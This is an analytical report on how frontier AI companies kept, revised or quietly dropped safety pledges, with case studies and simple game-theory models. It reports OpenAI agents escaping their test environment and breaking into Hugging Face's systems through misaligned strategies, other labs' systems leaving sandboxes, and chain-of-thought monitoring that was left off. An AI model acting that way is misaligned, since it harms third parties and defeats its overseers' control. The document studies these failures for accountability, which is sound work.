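- **8 July:** Agents regained access to the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.
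- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 July:** An OpenAI alert led to an investigation, which connected the company's models to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI admits much of this. During these tests, it did not apply the protections it uses for customers or run its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

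It is harder to establish that OpenAI broke a promise, because it had not clearly promised the one check that would have caught the problem. The 2023 White House commitments called for testing before release, and these tests were part of that work, but the commitments did not cover how to run a dangerous test safely. OpenAI had also promised to protect unreleased model weights, and its account does not report that anyone took them. At Seoul it agreed to assess risks during training only "as appropriate". Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical capability, and OpenAI had not given any model that rating by July.

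### The warnings from staff

Two employees had raised that check with top executives months earlier. They wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprinted a New York Times investigation. The critic Gary Marcus quoted more of the investigation in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

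If this is accurate, it adds a cause missing from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says that signs noticed by one team did not reach the people who could have acted on them. The e-mails were a more general warning, but they did reach people with the power to act, who put the schedule first. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Those rules would help concerns reach people who can act on them, but they would do little if top executives again decided that a release could not wait.

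OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and needs to improve faster. The reply, as given by Yang (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation, does not deny the e-mails. Yang also reports that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief make most day-to-day security decisions. The investigation appeared on 29 September, the day Brockman signed the White House accord. Ten days later, Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers who had helped investigate the incident.

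Yang notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers, although OpenAI has reported the most cases.

OpenAI has also corrected its diagnosis of the breach. Its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem but now understands that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A stronger sandbox contains such a model but does not change how it behaves, so OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the alignment failures and published their own report, so outsiders do not have to rely only on OpenAI's account of those failures.

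### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

The Preparedness Framework had a more direct test a few weeks later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. It paused work on Astra, according to Constantin, and from that day it monitored every use of the model that involved tools. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. It was the first Critical rating the company had given. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

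OpenAI reached the top threshold of its own framework, said so at once and slowed down. Its rules did not require it to notify any outside body, so the prompt announcement went further than they required. This is good evidence that an if-then commitment can influence a company even when the model is an important product.

This is weaker evidence that OpenAI's particular promise was sound. Version 2 of its framework left the safeguards for Critical models largely undefined, so OpenAI had to define them after it had a model that needed them. Then, on 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company's reason is that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as the background to OpenAI's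 stronger safeguards.

Those safeguards take up computing power and training time, which makes them more credible. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI requires it for tool-using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tests on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also paused such training for about two weeks on models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. After a severe alert, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

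OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished rewrite by early December. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. In November it said it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's current promises are spread across the 2025 framework, a compliance document and several posts. The posts have no version numbers, so a later retreat from one of them would be hard to spot.

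### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has revised its safety framework more often than OpenAI has revised its own. *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, with links that let readers compare them.

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises the thresholds in version 1.0 as covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model might reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model below it. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It also included a warning that Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company could cite this warning to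 excuse almost any omission, as long as a competitor was less careful.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing the new version for Google DeepMind, described an expanded set of risks and a refined process for assessing them. The two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether much the same danger belonged in a framework, and because each company writes its own, nobody had to reconcile them.

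The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, which must now be protected against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin, with decisions still left to the company's internal judgement. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its security standard on insiders a year earlier.

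Google DeepMind presents these revisions as improvements, and many of them are. But it does not explain in its announcements why it replaced a firm promise to hold back a model with more conditional language. That change led one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers to call the earlier pause commitments void.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro documentation

Google's best-known dispute over a broken promise concerns the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2023 Google had promised the White House a report for every significant new public release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card 22 days later, on 16 April, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

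When reporters asked about the missing card in early April, Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it had already carried out safety tests. It said it wanted to use a limited release to gather feedback and improve the model, and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute had examined the model.

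Google has a reasonable case that it kept the Seoul commitments, which call for openness about how a company carries out its framework but set no date for documenting a particular model. Its case is weaker on the 2023 promise. Google had opened the experimental model to ordinary users of its Gemini app within days, and they faced the same risks whatever the label. If calling a model "experimental" postpones the duty to report, the company can choose when that duty begins. The fairest verdict is that Google met the promise about three weeks late and explained the delay with a reading of "release" that few outsiders would have expected.

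### Meta's replacement

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it judged to pose a high risk of catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological harm unless it could reduce the risk. It also promised to stop developing a model whose risk was critical. Fourteen months later, Meta replaced this framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

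Several of the changes support that description. Meta added a section on loss of control, and it tests models before and after applying safeguards. The standards apply whether Meta releases a model's weights or keeps them private, which matters because the company has long been known for releasing them. Meta also promised Safety & Preparedness Reports containing test results, the reasons for each release decision, and "where our evaluations fell short". The first report covered Muse Spark, the model Meta launched alongside the framework.

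Meta says it made the change because more advanced models need a more advanced approach to safety. This reason would justify almost any revision. The announcement does not mention a shortfall under the 2025 framework or the promise to stop development, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the promises that companies have weakened or voided. The new reports could make later lapses easier to find, because Meta should report any shortfall in the testing it has promised to publish rather than leave outsiders to discover it.

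In April, Meta concluded from its tests that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a serious risk of loss of control. Later that year, Meta was among the companies that disclosed a system leaving its test environment. Yang does not identify the model, so the disclosure does not show that the April assessment was wrong, but the next report should cover such events.

### xAI's missed date

xAI published its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) on 10 February 2025, the deadline for the Seoul promise. In it, the company planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May. A second draft (xAI, 2025), dated 20 February, contains the same sentence, so the due date for the update could generously be read as 20 May. The next version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, about three months late on either reading.

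xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but its draft did not fully meet them. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered none of the models xAI was then selling or building. Its replacement was already overdue when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, though xAI had given the date as a plan, which is a little weaker than a promise, and had never called it binding.

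xAI has apparently never explained the delay. The introduction to the August version does not mention the draft or its date. It does extend the policy to models such as Grok without the old exemption, which was a real improvement, although it describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so it is unclear which of them the company had to follow.

Later versions have followed the law more closely. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, opens by stating that it complies with a new California statute on AI transparency. The version of 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) also uses terms from the European Union's code of practice. It sorts the behaviours xAI tests for into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that could be used for good or harm. When a company writes a framework to satisfy a statute, a missing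 or late version may also break the law.

### The four questions applied

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all refer to their previous frameworks, while xAI does not mention its earlier draft. The companies much less often state what they failed to do. Only OpenAI has done so at length, in an account of an incident. It identified safeguards it had not applied, gave causes and changed its rules to address them. If the rewritten Preparedness Framework includes that account and addresses the reported e-mails, it would answer all four questions better than anything these companies have published so far.

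Google DeepMind and Meta changed the design of their safety pledges without saying what had gone wrong, so it is hard to judge whether the changes address a past failure. Both companies explained what they were adding more fully than what they were removing. Some of the replacements are probably better than the originals, and a company that has broken no rule may feel it has nothing to admit. That is a weaker defence for not explaining when the company drops a promise to stop, because people who relied on the promise need to know it no longer applies.

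| Company | Promise | Outcome | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 for aligning superintelligence, over four years | Team reportedly never came close to 20%; OpenAI dissolved it in 2024 | The promise covered safety work across the company |
| OpenAI | Track the risk of persuasion (2023) | Dropped in April 2025 | Did not meet the new definition of severe harm |
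| OpenAI | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Announced Astra's possible rating within a day, paused work and added monitoring | Detailed public posts |
| OpenAI | Testing and security, with no clear duty to monitor internal tests | Models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Underestimated the model, left safeguards off and did not escalate early signs |
| Google DeepMind | Hold back a model or take other steps if safeguards are not ready (2024) | Later versions more conditional | None found for this change |
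| Google DeepMind | A report with every significant release (2023) | Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card came 22 days late | The release was experimental |
| Meta | Stop developing a model if its risk is critical (2025) | Framework replaced in April 2026; promise weakened or voided, according to the Future of Life Institute | More advanced models need a more advanced approach |
| xAI | Updated framework within three months of February 2025 | Published on 20 August 2025, about three months late | None found |

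## The constraints that defeat pledges

Companies that explain a lapse usually blame circumstances, such as competitors racing ahead, unclear tests, or Washington's loss of interest in regulation. These reasons may be true, but they are easy to give. To judge them, an outsider needs to know how each pressure would undo a pledge and what evidence would show that it had. Five pressures recur in the cases since 2023: competition, tests that cannot settle whether a threshold has been crossed, safeguards that one company cannot build alone, safety work that is passed over for computing power and staff, and a change in political climate. A company can also become less willing to keep a promise simply because it has come due.

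### Competition as a repeated game

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors.

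If two companies play this game only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But AI companies face the same choice with every new model, and a company that races now may lead its rival to race later. Suppose two companies play repeatedly. In each round, both earn 3 points if they both hold back and 1 point if they both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each company holds back until it sees the other race, then races in every round after that.

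The outcome depends on the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that a company gives the next round relative to this one. This weight reflects the company's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

- Holding back for good is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*).
- Breaking ranks is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

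A bigger prize makes restraint harder. If racing yields 9 instead of 5, perhaps because the next model could bring a lasting lead, the minimum weight rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. Slow detection also raises the minimum. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the breach, the racer gets 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*², so the minimum weight is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. With both changes, it is about 0.87.

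Now suppose a company believes there is a 30% chance in each round that somebody wins the race for good. Its weight on the future then cannot exceed 0.7. That is enough for restraint in the original game, but not if the prize rises to 9 or detection takes two rounds. A belief that AI will soon automate AI research therefore weakens restraint in two ways, because the company expects both a larger prize and an earlier end to the race. For this reason alone, a pledge that made sense in 2023 could fail in 2026, even if the people who made it were as sincere as before.

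The model has only two players, whereas in a real race every serious competitor would have to meet the condition. It counts the companies' gains and losses but not the harm to anyone else. It also leaves out false alarms, which could set off a race that nobody wanted, and governments, which could change the payoffs. A high weight on the future makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because if each company expects the other to race, both will.

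The most doubtful assumption is that everyone prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In the model, a trailing company might earn only 0.5 from mutual restraint, since it would stay behind. It would then need a weight of (5 − 0.5)/(5 − 1) = 1.125, which is impossible. Such a company would hold back only if its payoffs changed, however patient or closely monitored it was.

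If competition defeats a pledge, we would expect the company to weaken it soon after a rival's advance and to keep the promises that don't slow it down. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 fits this pattern only partly. The company did keep the promises that slowed it less, but it wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast about its competitors.

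### Thresholds that tests cannot settle

An if-then commitment depends on knowing whether its condition has been met, but tests often don't settle this before the next model arrives, as Anthropic found with biological weapons risk. A company then doesn't know whether its own duty has begun, and it has little evidence to persuade anyone else to act.

If the tests are the problem, independent evaluators with the same access should be unsure too. METR's 2026 reviews offer some support for this explanation, since METR judged it plausible but not certain that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If outsiders reached a clear answer and only the company remained in doubt, the more likely explanation would be that the company did not want to know.

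### The incentive not to find danger

The more a safeguard costs, the stronger a company's reason not to declare that its model needs it. Suppose a company believes there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs the company *C*, in safeguards and delay. Keeping quiet costs it *L* if the model turns out to be dangerous. A company that considers only its own interests will declare when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

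If *L* is 100 and the safeguard costs 5, the company declares once the probability passes 5%. If the safeguard costs 60, it waits until 60%. If evidence puts the probability at 30%, the company would declare with the cheaper safeguard but not with the expensive one, though the danger is the same. The public would want the safeguard at a lower probability than the company would, because *L* covers only the company's losses. If the total harm to everyone were 1,000, the public would want even the expensive safeguard from a probability of 6%.

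The incentive to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability is perverse because the most dangerous capabilities tend to need the most expensive safeguards. It can influence results without anyone lying, because staff decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how to read a borderline result. Karnofsky has described enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

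The prospect of a costly delay can also help by giving the company a reason to build the safeguard early. Anthropic says this happened with its biological and chemical filters. Those filters were achievable, but when a company cannot finish a safeguard in time, it can avoid the delay only by finding that the model does not need the safeguard.

An outsider can look for this incentive by comparing how a company treats similar doubts when the consequences differ. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out the biological danger and applied safeguards it was able to put in place. In February 2026, it found the AI R&D-4 threshold increasingly hard to rule out, but judged that its model had not crossed it. In November 2026, after removing the heaviest consequences, it announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. The incentive would produce this pattern, but the company's models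 had also improved a great deal by November, and three decisions are a small sample.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence to the contrary. The company announced a possible Critical rating within a day, even though that meant pausing work on the model. However, it had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks earlier, which had probably made keeping quiet riskier.

Some critics think the incentive discredits the whole approach. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the argument that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. He calls the failure graceful because the company noticed it. A narrower conclusion is that a company that pays for a safeguard should not be the only judge of whether it is needed.

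### Safeguards beyond one company's reach

A company can commit to a safeguard that would make the risk low without asking whether it could build it. This problem becomes apparent only as the company's models approach the threshold at which the safeguard is required. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR said that a model able to automate AI research might require security against hostile states, or assurances about the model's alignment, that "might not be technically possible even today".

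Anthropic supported its version of this explanation with RAND's finding that the highest of RAND's five security levels is currently impossible to reach. But for automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level lower. The finding therefore does not show that the standard Anthropic stopped promising was impossible to meet, though it may have been in the time available. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach such security within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

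That is a different problem, and the old policy called for delay in response. If a company finds the delay unacceptable because rivals would overtake it, the constraint is competition, even if the company cites engineering problems.

A safeguard is truly infeasible if no developer achieves it at any price and independent engineers predicted that none would. If a rival did achieve it, the company that failed to do so lacked time, money or willingness.

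### Computing power and staff

Leaders make a safety pledge once, but managers divide up chips and engineers every week. A product launch has a date and expected revenue, while a safety project can usually wait. Each postponement may be reasonable by itself, but after a year of them the company has missed its promise without anyone deciding to break it. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly lost out to other work in much this way.

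Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes its goals partly so that staff who need help from other teams can point to them.

The clearest evidence that safety work loses resources to other projects would be a record of what safety teams requested and what they received, but companies do not normally publish one. Timing is weaker evidence. Safety projects that slip in the weeks before each launch and recover afterwards are probably losing resources to the launch, while projects that slip all year round may just be hard.

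Safety projects also compete with one another. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect more ordinary security work. A promise to spend a fixed amount on one danger could make such neglect worse.

### A change in political climate

Some companies pledge to restrain themselves because they expect the government to bind their competitors later, or to help with safeguards they cannot build alone. If the government loses interest, these companies are held to their pledges without getting what they expected in return.

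Even a sympathetic government may act too slowly, since a pledge can fall due long before the law meant to support it is in place. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

If politics is the cause, companies should weaken their pledges after a political change and keep them where the law still backs them. The timing in the United States loosely fits. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order in January 2025, OpenAI loosened its framework that April, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. But models also became much more capable over the same period, which would have put pressure on these promises under any president. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, yet he says that the poor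 prospects for regulation were already well known when the new version was published, and that his main reason was the policy's design flaws.

The political climate can also change back. According to Axios, Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find long-hidden security flaws prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had listed an anti-regulatory climate among its reasons for rewriting its policy.

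### When a sincere promise comes due

Economists call a plan "time-inconsistent" if it looks best when someone makes it but no longer does when the time comes to carry it out. Safety pledges are prone to this because a company benefits from them early and has to make the sacrifices later. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A company gains those recruits when it makes the promise, perhaps years before it has to make sacrifices to keep it.

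Suppose a company immediately gains 4 units of value, in recruits and goodwill, by promising to pause if a certain condition is met. It sees a 30% chance that it will have to pause, which would lose it 10 units. The expected loss is 3 units, so the promise is worth making, and the company fully intends to keep it. Then the condition is met. The company already has the 4 units, and pausing would now lose it the full 10. If breaking the promise would lose it 6 units in trust, it is 4 units better off breaking the promise. It has learned nothing new about the danger, and it may have been honest throughout.

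Outsiders who foresee this will trust the promise less from the start. A company that means to keep its word therefore benefits from making the promise hard to back out of, because people will then believe it.

Time inconsistency would produce several years of real preparation, followed by a retreat shortly before the promise becomes burdensome. Anthropic spent heavily on its ASL-3 safeguards and then said it had chosen to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". A company that had honestly discovered a mistake would also want to correct it before it did any damage, so the direction of the changes is a better clue than their timing. A company that is only learning should sometimes make its burdensome promises stricter. Version 3.0 of the policy mostly tightened promises about disclosure and loosened promises about delay. That is consistent with time inconsistency, though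 Karnofsky's account of a badly designed policy would explain it too.

### Does collective action justify dropping the promise to pause?

Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing its promise was that a careful company cannot make the public safe by stopping alone. A company that stops does nothing about the risks its rivals create, and it gives up the research, influence and market position it might have used to reduce them. Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would take several leading developers in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

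Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 5% while a careful company leads and 15% if a careless rival takes over. If the careful company paused alone, it might persuade governments to slow everyone down, which would cut the chance to 2%. If the probability of persuading them is *q*, pausing leaves a risk of 2*q* + 15(1 − *q*) percent, which is below 5% only if *q* is greater than about 77%. If the rival would bring a risk of 7% instead of 15%, *q* only has to exceed 40%. The argument against pausing alone is therefore strong if rivals are much more dangerous and governments are very hard to persuade, and most objections challenge one of those two judgements.

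One objection is that Anthropic treated political will as something outside its control, when frontier developers are among the few organisations whose warnings can change it. Williams and Freund likewise want Anthropic to push harder for regulation. Events in 2026 strengthened their point, since Axios traces the growing pressure for government action to a series of disclosures by the developers.

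Anthropic can reply that it did speak up. In June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and in November Amodei proposed legislation. It can add that officials responded to evidence about Mythos that Anthropic did not have in February. This is a reasonable defence of its conduct since then, but the defence makes the timing of the rewrite look worse. Anthropic gave up its promise partly because the government was not interested, and six weeks later its own findings got the government's attention. That attention has so far produced a voluntary accord but no federal law, so the pessimists were not entirely wrong.

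A rival explanation is financial. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position would want to carry on whether or not the collective action argument was sound. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also appeals to commercial interests when arguing for slowing down together, writing that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

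Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. A financial motive would not refute Anthropic's argument, but it matters because the argument rests on estimates of how careless rivals are and how stubborn governments are, and Anthropic profits from high estimates. The best evidence against the financial explanation would be large sacrifices that Anthropic made and its rivals did not. The pause in general release that Anthropic announced in November could become such a sacrifice if it lasts.

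The remaining objection is that a pause could itself prompt governments to act. A company gives up little by issuing a warning, and a warning about a powerful product can even work as advertising. A company that stops selling loses money, so people have more reason to believe its warnings. Williams and Freund counted the loss of that signal among the drawbacks of version 3.0.

Karnofsky expects the opposite in a climate like that of early 2026. He argues that a company that paused while the evidence was ambiguous would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a proposal to slow down is more credible from a leading company than from one that has fallen behind. Events so far don't settle the question. Mythos alarmed officials in Washington while Anthropic was holding it back from general release, but the model's hacking ability may have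 impressed them more than the company's restraint. Nobody has yet tried a long pause on ambiguous evidence, which is the situation the old promise was meant to cover.

Amodei himself does not seem to accept the collective action argument fully. In his November essay, he writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". On a strict version of the argument, stopping alone would be pointless even then, because others would carry on. If he means what he wrote, he accepts that some dangers are too great for competition to excuse, which was the idea behind the original promise.

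The argument is persuasive against a promise to stop alone for as long as it takes, but much weaker against a short pause. A company could promise to stop for 60 days whenever it cannot show that a model's risks are acceptable, publish its evidence, ask rivals and governments to respond, and resume if nobody does. It would lose about two months of its lead, and accepting that loss would make its warning more credible. Karnofsky would probably object that any rigid rule may one day force a company into something unwise, but a time limit would limit the harm. Anthropic's published reasons do not explain why it had to choose between an open-ended promise and almost no promise.

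### Matching the pledge to the constraint

A strict pledge can still fail if it is strict about the wrong thing. Each design below addresses one constraint. Some are already in use, and others are only proposals or possibilities.

| Constraint | Design that would address it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Promises that take effect when rivals match them, with fast detection of breaches | Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors | Companies know little about one another's safeguards |
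| Inconclusive tests | Apply the stricter safeguards unless tests can rule the danger out | ASL-3 in May 2025; Astra in August 2026 | False alarms are expensive |
| Incentive not to declare a threshold | Let someone who does not bear the cost make the judgement | None in force; embedded evaluators could take on the role | Evaluators may have access but no authority |
| Safeguards out of reach | Dated steps the company can take, plus a public account of the remaining gap | Anthropic's roadmap and Risk Reports | The gap may stay open |
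| Computing power and staff | A minimum budget or headcount, with published figures | Proposed by Williams and Freund | Spending does not guarantee results |
| Political climate | A minimum level of protection that does not depend on new laws | Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 | The minimum may be low |
| Time inconsistency | A long notice period before any weakening takes effect | None known | Slows down good corrections too |

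Outside evaluation, now a popular idea, addresses only part of this list. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement to fix what they find. Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a motive to look hard for problems, but also to exaggerate them.

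In the repeated game, a good evaluator shortens the time it takes to detect a breach. That can lower the minimum weight on the future from 0.71 to 0.5, but it doesn't reduce what a company gains from a breach. If a breach yields 9, a penalty of 4 would bring the minimum back down from 0.75 to 0.5. Companies might struggle to arrange such a penalty among themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between them are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

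## Why a new pledge seldom discusses the old one

A company that gave in to competition, or gave its safety team too little computing power, could still admit it in two sentences of its next pledge. No signatory of the White House accord of 2026 is known to have explained why the accord has no such sentences, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The two with the most evidence are that nobody had the job of reporting on the old pledge, and that a company seems to attract more criticism for openly giving up a promise than for quietly editing it. The evidence for other explanations, such as changes of government, fear of lawsuits and the need for every signatory's consent, is mostly indirect.

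### No official record, and a new government

The White House brokered the 2023 commitments without appointing anyone to monitor them. The lack of a monitor is documented, but its effect on later pledges is an inference. Anyone drafting the 2026 accord who wanted to describe how the companies had performed would have had no official record to use. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* mentions progress updates by Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024, but the companies wrote these themselves and had good reason to emphasize what had gone well.

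The subject became awkward after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, as the same article shows. FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep the commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not directly answer the question, and the article includes no reply from the other seven. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought it "safe to say" that Trump would not honour the commitments in full.

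Most of the companies were therefore avoiding the subject almost two years before the accord. They may have seen no benefit in reminding a new president of his predecessor's pledge, though none of them gave that as a reason. But partisan rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the British and South Korean governments had no quarrel with the Biden White House when they reused its commitments at Seoul without naming them. Partisan rivalry also doesn't explain why Google DeepMind and Meta wrote so little about what they had removed from their own frameworks.

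### How the press received version 3.0

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is the best available example of a company explaining why it changed a pledge and getting unfavorable coverage as a result. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from the company's core safety promises. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and Semafor wrote that the company was easing restrictions "to avoid slowing development". By giving its reasons, Anthropic had given journalists a motive to put in the headline. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* went on to call a pause "basically pointless" when everybody else was "blazing ahead", a phrase used by Anthropic's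 chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

Quieter changes seem to have attracted less attention. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024 but left this off its list of notable changes, and the change is not known to have produced comparable headlines. In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the escape clause that the company announced became a news headline, while a former employee had to point out the unlisted change on fine-tuned models.

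This is suggestive, but the changes were not equally important. Anthropic's promise to pause was far better known than a clause about fine-tuning, and PC Gamer described the company as arguably the last major developer to emphasize its safety responsibilities. A broken promise by such a company would have been news however it came out. A company can realistically edit a footnote without announcing it, but Anthropic could not have hidden a change to its most famous promise for long, because people who followed the policy closely would have looked for the pause in the new text.

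Specialists often gave Anthropic credit. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change in advance and wrote that breaking commitments officially was "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", but he insisted that it had still broken promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should be held accountable for promising it. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety".

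Explaining a lapse also invites questions that a company can avoid by staying silent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that there had been no single moment of decision, but recalled that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely visible to staff by January 2025, thirteen months before its release. Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 during that time, and both kept the promise to pause. Thomas also conceded that many employees, including Thomas, had once presented the commitments as more ironclad than they should have.

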